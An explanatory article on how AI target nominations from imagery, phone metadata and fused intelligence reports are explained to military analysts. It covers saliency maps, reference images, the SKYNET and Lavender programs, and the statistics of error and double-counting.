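Analysts could benefit from an audit without seeing any heat maps. If developers found that a classifier recognised BTR-70s largely by the ground around them, they could tell analysts to distrust that label in unfamiliar terrain. The warning would apply to every BTR-70 nomination, and analysts would know what the model was using as well as where it was in the image. Müller reports that combining a map with a description of what the model recognised in the highlighted area generally worked better than a map alone. But in one study on telling similar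 classes apart, the combination did not help people understand the model's mistakes either.

*From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project on explaining object detectors to military users, aims to provide more of this kind of information. It includes a method for showing how much a detector relied on an infrared camera and how much on a colour camera, and how reliable each camera was in the conditions at the time. If a detector had labelled a vehicle at night almost entirely from its heat, an analyst would know to check whether a logging truck with a warm engine would look the same.

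## Reference images and other example-based explanations

A saliency map can direct the analyst to the load behind the cab, but it can't show what the load on a real launcher looks like. An example-based explanation can, because it places pictures of known objects beside the new image to support the label. For the vehicle at the road junction, the analyst might see three earlier satellite images of missile launchers.

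Imagery analysts already work in a similar way. A recognition guide shows a vehicle from several sides, often next to others that people confuse it with. Wright State University's *video games could help identify security threats* (2012) describes an aid for analysts that Mary Fendley, a human factors researcher, designed with support from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The aid had an "image bank" with several views of each target, a marking procedure to keep analysts from overlooking things, and a message board about objects recently spotted in the area. *Decision Aiding to Overcome Biases in Object Identification* (2012) reports that an aid with the same purpose made people faster and more accurate and reduced their false positives. If that aid also had several parts, the reference pictures may explain only some of the improvement.

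Zelnio and Fendley (2018), in *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, later tested a decision aid on optical and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The aid made people more accurate and more confident, but slower. They trusted it more with optical images, but their aided answers were more accurate with SAR images, so trust was a poor guide to performance. Higher accuracy with the aid doesn't necessarily mean that people caught its errors, because they could have improved by accepting the answers of an aid that was more accurate than they were.

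Software usually chooses its example images because they resemble the vehicle at the junction, whereas the editor of a recognition guide chooses pictures before anyone has seen that vehicle. Choosing by resemblance makes comparison easier, but the images are then not a fair sample of launchers.

### How software finds the examples

The most common method is to look for nearest neighbours. Before a network computes its logits, it reduces the picture to a list of numbers called features. The software compares this list with the lists for pictures in the training data and retrieves those at the smallest distance:

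distance between pictures *q* and *g* = √ Σ (*f*ᵢ(*q*) − *f*ᵢ(*g*))²

Suppose a network has only three features: a cylindrical load, a long chassis and upright stakes. A logging truck scores 4, 5 and 2 on them. A launcher under netting scores 4, 5 and 1, so its distance from the truck is 1. A launcher with its tube raised scores 1, 5 and 0, so its distance is 3.6. The software will show the analyst the closer match, the launcher under netting, although the picture with the raised tube would make the difference from a logging truck much clearer.

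The features may also describe the background. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of an ibex that software labelled "parachute" because the photograph resembled pictures of parachutes against a cloudy blue sky. Anyone who saw those pictures would reject the label. A radar classifier that recognises a BTR-70 by the ground around it might retrieve images of vehicles in similar fields, but an untrained person would have trouble noticing.

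Software can keep a few representative examples of each label, called prototypes, instead of searching the training data each time. A prototype may be a whole picture or part of one, such as a typical launch tube. Some networks learn such parts during training and label a new picture by how well it matches them. In preliminary tests, displays with more than ten prototypes were too dense for ordinary users.

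Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen used matched parts instead. Their software shortlists the 50 labelled pictures most similar to the new one. It divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, pairs patches in the new picture with similar ones in each shortlisted picture, and ranks the shortlist by the five best pairs. The most common label among the top 20 pictures becomes the answer. The user sees up to five pictures with that label, with boxes around the matching patches. These examples are faithful because they helped to determine the label. If a separate classifier chooses the label and the software looks up similar pictures afterwards, those pictures may have had no part in the choice.

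### Everyday objects, dogs and birds

Tests of such examples on ordinary photographs have had mixed results. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Everyone saw the confidence score, and some also saw either a saliency map or the three nearest training pictures with the same label.

On everyday objects and animals, people shown the three pictures were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for those shown Grad-CAM maps and 72.4 percent for those shown the score alone. The pictures helped when they plainly differed from the image being classified. For example, when the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the real lorikeets beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Saliency maps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right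 or wrong, a weakness that also appears in the studies Müller reviewed.

On dog breeds, the three example pictures seemed to lower accuracy, with people right 57.2 percent of the time, against 61.7 percent with the score alone. But two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, half of them because the researchers had subtly altered the test images to mislead the classifier. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people did best with the example pictures, at 82.9 percent. One likely reason for the reversal is that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. A display can therefore rank first or last depending on how many errors the test contains. On the altered dog images, where every label was wrong, people caught the most errors with the score alone, because the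 example pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. Telling a T-72 from a T-90 is more like telling similar dog breeds apart than like telling a lorikeet from a bee-eater.

In the 2022 experiment on matched parts, 355 people judged labels for 200 bird species, and half of the labels were wrong. The table shows three of the displays, with d′ and c calculated from the group rates.

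| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 90% | 41% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Similar pictures as well | 96% | 33% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Pictures with matched parts | 86% | 53% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

People shown similar pictures accepted the most wrong labels, even though they had the highest sensitivity, meaning they were best at telling correct labels from wrong ones. The pictures seem to have made them so willing to accept labels that this ability didn't help them catch errors. Matched parts made people less willing to accept labels. However, each display had its own classifier and test pictures, so some of the difference in sensitivity may come from errors being easier to spot in some displays than in others.

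A fairer comparison used the same matched pictures with and without the boxes. People were right 69.7 percent of the time with the boxes and 65.7 percent without, a significant difference. On everyday objects, though, the boxes made no clear difference, and people with no examples did best, at 81.6 percent. That conflicts with the 2021 result, though the different classifiers and pictures may explain why.

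All these people, including those with only a label and score, had also seen six representative pictures of the named species before each decision, something like a page from a recognition guide. The software had selected the additional pictures, unlike those six, for their resemblance to the bird in question. People who saw the additional pictures rejected fewer wrong labels.

### Examples that show the label at its best

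Reference images can mislead because the software searches for the closest matches. Suppose it has 500 pictures of launchers, and each has a 1 percent chance of looking almost the same as a logging truck because of netting or a poor viewing angle. If the software drew three pictures at random, the chance that all three would look like the truck is about one in a million. But it picks the closest matches, and the chance that the collection contains at least three lookalikes is 88 percent. An analyst looking at a logging truck will therefore usually see three real launchers that look almost the same.

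If a real launcher always gets three close matches, such matches are only 1.14 times as likely for a launcher as for a logging truck. By Bayes' rule, they should raise the probability of a launcher from 92 percent to 93 percent. An analyst who assumes the three pictures show typical launchers will become much more certain than that.

Examples also made people more lenient towards errors in experiments with handwritten digits. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes studies by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a network's readings of digits. When the network was wrong, people who saw three similar digits from its training data rated the reading as more correct than people who did not, although they still recognised it as an error. The examples did not raise ratings of correct readings. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) repeated the result with 165 people.

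Reading SAR images takes training, unlike reading familiar digits. Ford and Keane gave 96 English speakers both familiar digits and numerals from Kannada, an Indian script. With the Kannada numerals, people took longer and found it harder to tell right readings from wrong ones, even with three examples and a reference picture of each numeral. They lacked a sense of how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. A novice comparing two SAR images has the same difficulty, because a missing bright spot may mean a different vehicle or only a different angle. Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether the examples helped or hurt with the unfamiliar script.

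Marking the matching parts doesn't always guard against this. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) describes a pot pie decorated with lemons that a network labelled "lemon". In one set of pictures, people rated ambiguous errors like this 3.04 for correctness on average when boxes marked the matching features, and 2.83 when they saw the examples alone. The researchers picked the ambiguous pictures only after seeing the ratings, so the result is tentative, but it makes sense because the box does contain a lemon. A box around the logging truck's load would likewise match one real cylinder to another. With the birds, however, the boxes could expose a poor match or irrelevant background.

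### Pictures of the runner-up

One remedy is to show what else the object could be. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays of five pictures each. Participants judged whether software had labelled birds correctly, with the labels drawn from a set in which half were wrong. One group of 33 people saw the five closest-matching pictures with the label the software had chosen. Another group of 27 saw the closest-matching picture for each of the software's five most probable labels.

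| | Chosen label only | Five most probable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |

People who saw the alternatives caught more than twice as many errors. They were also more reluctant to accept any label, but their higher d′ suggests that the alternatives also helped them tell correct labels from wrong ones. This is better evidence than the 2022 comparison between displays, because both groups judged labels from the same classifier and the same pool of pictures. But the groups were small, and all the participants came from the researchers' institution.

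If the same changes applied to 100 nominations, eight of them wrong, the analyst would reject about two more wrong nominations but also about ten more correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong nomination were nearly five times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

*PCNN* somewhat exaggerates the problem it sets out to solve. It cites the 2022 bird experiment as showing that people given similar pictures accepted 81.5 percent of wrong labels. They actually accepted 81.5 percent of all labels, right and wrong together, and 67 percent of the wrong ones.

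*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites other studies in which evidence for alternative answers reduced overreliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. It proposes showing such evidence only when the user's trust is high, in the hope that users will reject correct advice less often. However, Bansal and colleagues' two-sided explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Pictures may work better than highlighted words because a person can compare two birds directly.

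Software can also make the comparison itself. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two pictures show the same species, and multiplied each label's confidence score by that network's score for the label's nearest picture. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.8 to 88.6 percent, and of a weaker one from 63.0 to 74.5 percent. It took about seven times as long, but still less than a tenth of a second per picture. An armed force could use this method to correct some labels before an analyst sees them, then show the analyst the alternatives for the rest.

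The runner-up display can mislead an analyst when the right label isn't among the options. It was rarely missing for the bird classifier, whose ten most probable labels included the right one 98.6 percent of the time. But suppose a detector has no "logging truck" label and nominates a logging truck as a launcher, with "tanker truck" as the runner-up. The analyst could correctly decide that the vehicle looks more like a launcher than a tanker, and accept the wrong nomination with more confidence than before.

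### Pictures of past false alarms

A collection of past false alarms could fill that gap. Once someone discovers that a supposed launcher was a logging truck, the software can store the picture and show it beside similar nominations, even if the detector has no label for logging trucks.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. When Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained their comparison network on pairs of species that the classifier had difficulty separating, the combined system reached 88.6 percent accuracy, compared with 86.6 percent when they used pairs involving random species. Training on lookalikes helped the software more, and lookalikes may help people more too, but this would have to be tested with analysts.

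Such a collection would contain only the errors people had found. An undetected decoy would remain in the files labeled as a launcher, and the software might later show it as a reference image for another decoy.

The size of each collection also affects how convincing its best match looks. Suppose one in 20 pictures of logging trucks closely resembles the vehicle at the junction, but only one in 100 pictures of launchers does. The chance of at least one close match is then 46 percent among 12 pictures of logging trucks and 99 percent among 500 pictures of launchers. The launcher will usually seem the better match, even though any given picture of a logging truck is more likely to closely resemble the vehicle.

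Designers could correct for this by drawing 12 pictures at random from the launcher collection and searching only those for the closest one. The chance of a close match to a launcher would then be 11 percent, about a quarter of the chance for a logging truck.

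## Nominations drawn from signals and behaviour

An analyst can check whether a vehicle is a launcher by comparing it with pictures of launchers, but cannot tell from a picture whether someone is a militant. Software can still nominate people from their phone records by searching for those who behave like people already on a list.

### From phone records to a score

Phone networks record which phone called which, when, for how long and through which mast. Intelligence services call these records metadata, because they describe calls without containing the words spoken. Software turns each phone's metadata into features, such as calls per day, the number of handsets used with one SIM card, or the towns the phone passed through.

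The Intercept (2015), an American news site, published two leaked presentations about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program for finding suspects in Pakistani phone records. The behaviour-analytics slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) list features such as low phone use, incoming calls only, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, overnight trips and shared contacts. The other presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes using 80 features to search for al-Qaeda couriers.

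The software also needs labelled cases, in this case people the NSA already believed were couriers. One method averages their features into a profile of a typical courier and scores every other phone by its distance from that profile. Another is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree puts a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it received more calls than it made, and votes "courier" or "not courier". If 92 trees in 100 vote "courier", the score is 0.92. Someone then sets a cut-off, and every phone that scores above it becomes a nomination or a lead for analysts.

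Nominations based on emissions work similarly but usually concern equipment. Software measures a radar signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, and compares them with those of known radars. Engineers can check a radar's label physically by switching on a captured radar and recording what it transmits, but they have no such test for whether someone belongs to an armed group.

### Features with weights

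The obvious way to explain such a score is a list of features with weights. Developers often compute the weights as Shapley values, the method that divided a radar classifier's accuracy among vehicle, shadow and clutter. Here it divides one person's score among that person's features:

weight of a feature = average, over all orders of adding the features, of (score after adding it − score before adding it)

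Suppose software rates a taxi driver 92 out of 100 as a likely militant because he changes phones often and is in a group chat with a known militant. The software finds the rating without a feature by replacing his value for that feature with other people's values and averaging the resulting ratings.

| What the software uses about the driver | Rating |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4 |
| Phone changes only | 14 |
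| Group chat only | 44 |
| Both | 92 |

The phone changes raise the rating by 10 points if the software adds them first and by 48 if it adds them after the group chat, an average of 29. The same calculation gives 59 for the group chat. The analyst would see an average rating of 4, plus 59 for the group chat and 29 for the phone changes, which makes 92.

Both facts may be true, and the analyst could confirm them from the records. But the driver may share a chat with a militant because they live in the same street, and he may change phones because he buys old ones that break. The weights show how much each fact changed the rating, but they are no evidence that a change of that size was justified.

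A feature can also become a weaker sign of membership while its weight in the software stays the same. Suppose 60 percent of fighters and 15 percent of civilians change phones often, and one person in 50 is a fighter. About one in 13 frequent changers is then a fighter. In a war, people lose their phones, flee and borrow phones from relatives. If half of all civilians now change phones often, only about one in 42 frequent changers is a fighter. Software trained before the war would still add the same 29 points for frequent phone changes, and its explanation would look the same.

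A list of weights can expose some errors. If most of a man's rating came from a phone that a known operative used two years ago, the analyst could ask whether the phone had changed hands, and might compare recordings of the two men's voices. The list is useful in this case because it shows a specific way the nomination could be wrong, and the analyst has evidence other than the score to check it against.

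### SKYNET's error rates across 55 million phones

The NSA applied SKYNET to about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan (strictly, phone identifiers, of which one person may have several). The software had only seven known couriers to learn from. To test it, staff left out each courier in turn, trained it on the rest, and compared the missing courier's score with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. The table shows the false-alarm rate at a cut-off that misses half of the couriers, and the number of false alarms that rate implies for 55 million phones.

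| Method | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra labelled phones | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The last row is far better than the first, but if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the software found 500 of them, about nine in ten phones above the cut-off would still belong to people who were not couriers.

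These rates are also rough. In a test with 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones. Seven couriers are too few to measure a miss rate, since finding four of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent.

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports a harsher criticism from Patrick Ball, director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said the NSA's assessment was worthless if the agency trained and tested on the same records. The objection fails for the couriers, because staff held each one out of the training data. It may hold for the ordinary phones, because the slides don't show whether the 100,000 used in the test were also used for training. If they were, the forest could have memorised those phones as harmless, and the real false-alarm rate would be higher than the test suggested.

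The slides contain no proposal to act on every phone above that cut-off. The NSA looked instead at the 500 phones with the highest scores and found that its analysts had already "tasked" 21 of them, or selected them for surveillance. A random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one on average, so the software was finding phones that interested the agency. It is unknown whether the other 479 belonged to couriers.

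The top-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and a reporter who meets militants will travel and make calls much as a courier does. An explanation listing his trips and contacts could therefore have been accurate even if the label was wrong. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about him.

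Zaidan already had a watch-list number when SKYNET picked him out, so the software did not create the suspicion. The slide also showed his job, the most innocent explanation of his behaviour, beside the accusation, so more information on the screen would not necessarily have helped.

It is unclear what the agency did with SKYNET's results. The slides describe analysts evaluating and prioritising travel reports, but they don't link any score to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, challenged press accounts of the program. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking generally. Searching for couriers was sensible, since the CIA had found bin Laden partly by following a courier's calling patterns.

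### Lavender: allegations and denials

The NSA wrote the SKYNET slides, but most public information about Lavender comes from people whose accounts the Israeli military contradicts. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces responded in a statement to the Guardian, published as IDF *Response as Sent to the Guardian*.

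| | Officers, as Abraham reports | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
| What it produced | Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect, to check that the target was a man | An independent examination of each target by an analyst |
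| Errors | About 10 percent | No figure given |

According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand about two weeks into the war. They judged 90 percent to be right, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The officers also said the army usually struck nominated people at home, so a wrong nomination also endangered the person's family.

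The reported check would have caught few of these errors. Officers listened for a male voice, assuming that a woman on the list must be a mistake because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, "B.", said the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would reveal that a phone now belonged to a wife, but not that it belonged to a brother. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

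Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under two weeks, so time was not the only constraint. One officer defended the short review by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that outsiders learn very little about who is being killed from a signature given in seconds. If the officers' account is right, that seems true for a civilian man whom the software marked in error.

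The accounts of six people with first-hand knowledge are substantial evidence, though they don't agree on everything. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, while others said approval to follow Lavender automatically came about two weeks in. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) has since introduced a film with testimonies from people responsible for the bombing. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

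The denial is also hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers have said in public. The military told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, which is likely but unproven. If so, the military has in effect acknowledged the scoring, and the dispute is over how carefully analysts examined the people with high scores.

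### A rating without an answer key

Developers can calibrate a confidence score for identifying launchers because someone can usually establish what was in the test pictures. For membership of an armed group, they have only a list of people the intelligence service already suspects and a much larger population in which some people are militants and most aren't.

The tool in the 2023 presentation used a technique for this situation called positive-unlabelled learning. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), explains that the software works out how similar each person is to the confirmed cases and converts the similarity into a rating from 1 to 100. In a simple version, it estimates how often people with a given pattern of behaviour are on the list already. That is a different quantity from how often they are militants:

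share already listed = share who are militants × share of militants already listed

Suppose 1,000 people have the same pattern and 120 of them are on the list. If the service has already identified a fifth of all militants, about 600 of the 1,000 are militants. If it has identified three fifths, only about 200 are. The software has the same data in both cases, so it would give the same score whether the probability was 60 percent or 20 percent. Someone has to know how many militants remain undiscovered to convert the score into a probability, and B. told Abraham that the army "didn't know who the junior operatives were" before the war.

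The score may still rank people in a useful order, which helps a service decide whom to investigate first. But that order depends on the listed militants being typical of the rest. An intelligence service is more likely to have found militants who used their phones carelessly, so a disciplined fighter could score lower than his talkative cousin. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer interviewed alongside Rehak, describes Lavender's rating as the probability of membership in, or closeness to, a militant group, and a fighter's cousin is close to the group without belonging to it.

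The reported 90 percent accuracy has the same weakness. The staff who checked the sample had to decide who was a militant, presumably from other intelligence files. If 60 of the 300 people sampled were civilians and the staff identified only half of them from the files, they would have recorded 90 percent accuracy when the true figure was 80 percent. Sampling error is a smaller problem, at only about three points either way.

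The 90 percent figure also would not hold for every cut-off. B. said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. If 90 percent of the 20,000 highest-rated people were militants but only 60 percent of the next 17,000 were, extending the list to 37,000 would reduce its accuracy to 76 percent and raise the number of civilians on it from 2,000 to 8,800. An analyst who had heard that the system was 90 percent accurate could not detect this drop from the nominations themselves.

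### Labels that confirm themselves

One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. Software trained this way will give other civil defence workers high ratings, and an explanation will correctly show that they resemble known operatives.

Such an error can grow if accepted nominations become training data. Suppose a list of 100 supposed fighters includes ten civil defence workers. The software trains on the list and nominates 1,000 more people, 200 of them civilians. The analysts can check the nominations only against the records behind the rating, so they accept everyone. The developers add all 1,000 to the list, which raises the share of civilians on it from 10 to 19 percent. If they then test the software against the new list, each of those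 200 civilians counts as a correct nomination. Killing a suspect also removes a chance to correct the label, because his later behaviour can no longer contradict it.

Abraham's sources did not describe a loop of this kind, but SKYNET's slides describe something closer to one. To get more labelled phones, staff searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The new examples were therefore people who already looked like couriers to an analyst. Because the software also measured travel, some of the fall in false alarms may reflect how well it had learned the analysts' idea of a courier.

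The 21 tasked phones raise the same doubt. The slides treat them as a hopeful sign that the detector works outside the test, but an analyst may have tasked a phone because of the same travel and contacts that gave it a high score. In Zaidan's case, the earlier suspicion and the high score could both have come from his reporting. The behaviour-analytics slides recommend checking a group of suspicious phones for shared contacts and meeting places, then repeating this with the phones it finds. If the starting group contains a journalist, the second round will include his sources and perhaps his colleagues.

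Developers could limit the damage by training only on people whose membership was established without the software, such as captured fighters, and by checking a random sample of people both above and below the cut-off. They would then have few examples to learn from, which is presumably why the NSA looked for more than the seven it had.

### Experiments with tables of personal data

In the closest experiments, by Alufaisan and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Chan, people judged strangers from a few recorded facts. Explanations clearly improved accuracy only in Chan's experiment, where they complemented information that only the participants had. On this evidence, a list of weights would mainly help an analyst who has information about the person that the software lacks.

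The tasks in these three studies were very different from reviewing a signals-based nomination. Participants judged familiar facts, such as someone's age or education, with no lives at stake. An analyst would have to interpret a pattern of handset changes in a foreign city at war, where some people are deliberately hiding what they do. The most important difference is that the experimenters knew the right answers and could count how many errors people caught. None of the studies tested whether Shapley weights help a trained analyst reject a wrongly suspected person.

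Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving analysts invented phone records in which a known number of the users are fighters. But they would have to decide how the invented fighters use their phones, and if they based that on intelligence files, analysts would score well for agreeing with the files.

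## Why several sources can make a wrong nomination look certain

An analyst who can't verify a nomination from one source will usually look for others that support it. Software can do the same through fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one judgement or score. Agreement among sources is good evidence if they could have disagreed, but if they all repeat the same mistake, fusion makes a doubtful nomination look certain.

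### Multiplying the odds

Suppose software nominates a house as a meeting place for fighters. One in five houses like it is such a place, so the odds are 1 to 4 before any reports arrive. Then a signals report places a known fighter's phone at the house, a partner service's file lists the address as a safe house, and a travel analysis finds that a suspect goes there every week. Each of these reports is four times as likely to appear if the house is a meeting place as if it isn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. Fusion multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

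odds after fusion = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × ratio of report 3

The result is ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4, or odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94 percent.

This calculation is correct only if the reports are independent of one another once we know whether the house is a meeting place. For example, an ordinary house with one misleading report must be no more likely than other ordinary houses to get a second. The reports are not independent if the partner service took the address from the phone intercept and the travel analysis followed the same phone. The second and third reports would then have appeared whether or not the house was a meeting place, so their ratios are 1. The odds are ¼ × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, which is a probability of 50 percent. If the fighter has given the phone to his brother, all three reports are wrong.

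Many real cases fall between these extremes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model each source as either right or wrong, and each report as repeating its source's answer with occasional random errors. The table applies that model to the house, with each report right 80 percent of the time.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Combined ratio | Probability of a meeting place |
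|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 58% |
| 1 (copies) | 4 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the gain. At that level the shared source is wrong about one time in ten, and more reports from it can't correct that. A hundred agreeing reports would still leave the probability at about 70 percent.

### How reports come to share an error

The simplest cause is shared data. If a database gives the wrong position for a phone mast, a travel analysis and a contact analysis that both use it will place the phone on the same wrong street. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes similar problems in robots, whose sensor streams may reuse the same map or prior assumption. A shared assumption alone can produce false certainty. Suppose two programs each assume that 80 percent of the men in a compound are fighters and have no other information.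 Each reports odds of 4 to 1 that any given man there is a fighter. Software that multiplies these odds gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent, with no evidence about him.

Cueing, in which one sensor's detection directs another sensor to the same spot, can lead a fusion program to count some of the same evidence twice. Suppose a camera program labels 80 percent of launchers and 20 percent of ordinary trucks as launchers, so that a launcher label multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 4. A radar now directs the camera only to vehicles that carry a long metal cylinder. The program still recognises 80 percent of the launchers, but it also mislabels 60 percent of the trucks that the radar has picked out. For these vehicles, the label should multiply the odds by only about 1.3, so a fusion program that multiplies them by 4 will count much of the radar's evidence again.

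An analyst's own note can also return as a source. Suppose an analyst sees a detected vehicle and writes "possible launcher" in a file. Fusion software later treats the note as a human report and raises the vehicle's score. In circular reporting, a claim passes between organisations and returns to the first, where it looks like confirmation. *State Estimation* (2026) describes a numerical version, in which two platforms take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each estimate they receive as new information. If both start with the same estimate of a launcher's position, with a standard error of 100 metres, the calculated standard error falls to 22 metres after six exchanges, although neither platform has taken another measurement.

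Press reports carry the same risk. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles. They consider this a lower bound because their sample was missing many of the near-copies.

Models trained on the same labels can share errors even if they examine different images. If the people who labelled a collection mistook some logging trucks for launchers, two detectors trained on it may well both call the next logging truck a launcher. In Flynn and colleagues' radar experiment, averaging 25 networks with the same gap in their training didn't help. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that larger and more accurate language models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies.

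### What engineers do about it

The most direct remedy is to label each report with an identifier for the observation it came from, so that the software counts each observation only once. Platforms can also share only the difference between a new measurement and its predicted value, instead of their whole estimates, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends.

Tracking requires every organisation in the chain to keep the identifiers, and a service that protects its informants has reason to remove them. Software can try to reconstruct missing links from the text, but simple methods fail when the text has been reworded. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92 percent of edited reprints to the original article, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked how many names in an article were new, detected most of the machine rewrites but only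 17 percent of naturally occurring articles from the same source. Even complete records can miss a shared cause of error, since two cameras that photograph the same decoy have separate and accurate records.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, review a method for cases where nobody can keep track of the dependence. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 to combine estimates of quantities such as position. Each estimate has a covariance matrix, *P*, which describes how large its errors are likely to be in each direction. The inverse of the matrix measures how much information the estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds the inverses of the two estimates, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average, with ω between 0 and 1:

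*P*⁻¹ = ω*P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹

Covariance intersection averages the estimates, so a second estimate that is a copy of the first adds nothing. However, it gives a wider margin of error when the estimates are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example. Suppose a radar locates a launcher to within 10 metres east to west and 50 metres north to south, while a drone locates it to within 50 metres east to west and 10 metres north to south. If the two estimates are independent, fusing them as such gives an error of 9.8 metres in each direction, while covariance intersection with equal weights gives 13.9 metres.

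Covariance intersection is safe only if no input's error is understated. If the radar uses a map that is 200 metres out and its stated error doesn't include this, the combined estimate may be badly wrong but have a narrow margin of error. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proved that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates whose dependence is completely unknown, but this need not hold for three or more. Analysts often know something about the dependence, for example that two reports used the same satellite pass. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes such partial knowledge as a subject of active research.

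The same caution can mislead analysts on yes-or-no questions. Averaging the evidence from the three reports about the house, instead of adding it up, gives a combined ratio of 4 and a probability of 50 percent. That is right if the reports are copies. If they are independent, the correct probability is 94 percent, and an analyst who relied on the 50 percent figure would discard many real targets.

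Discounting is a compromise that gives each additional report less weight. For *k* reports with normally distributed errors and a correlation of ρ, the standard formula is:

number of independent reports they are worth = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, the three reports provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, which puts the probability at 77 percent. This differs from the exact figure of 70 percent in the table because the formula only approximates yes-or-no reports. The larger difficulty is estimating the correlation, which takes many past cases in which people later learned the truth. Intelligence services have few such cases for hidden meeting places.

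### Language models that combine reports

An armed force could also give all the reports to a language model and ask for an overall judgement. Shao and colleagues tested four models on 2,976 invented cases, each with six reports from two sources. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the evidence almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, when it should have counted them as one.

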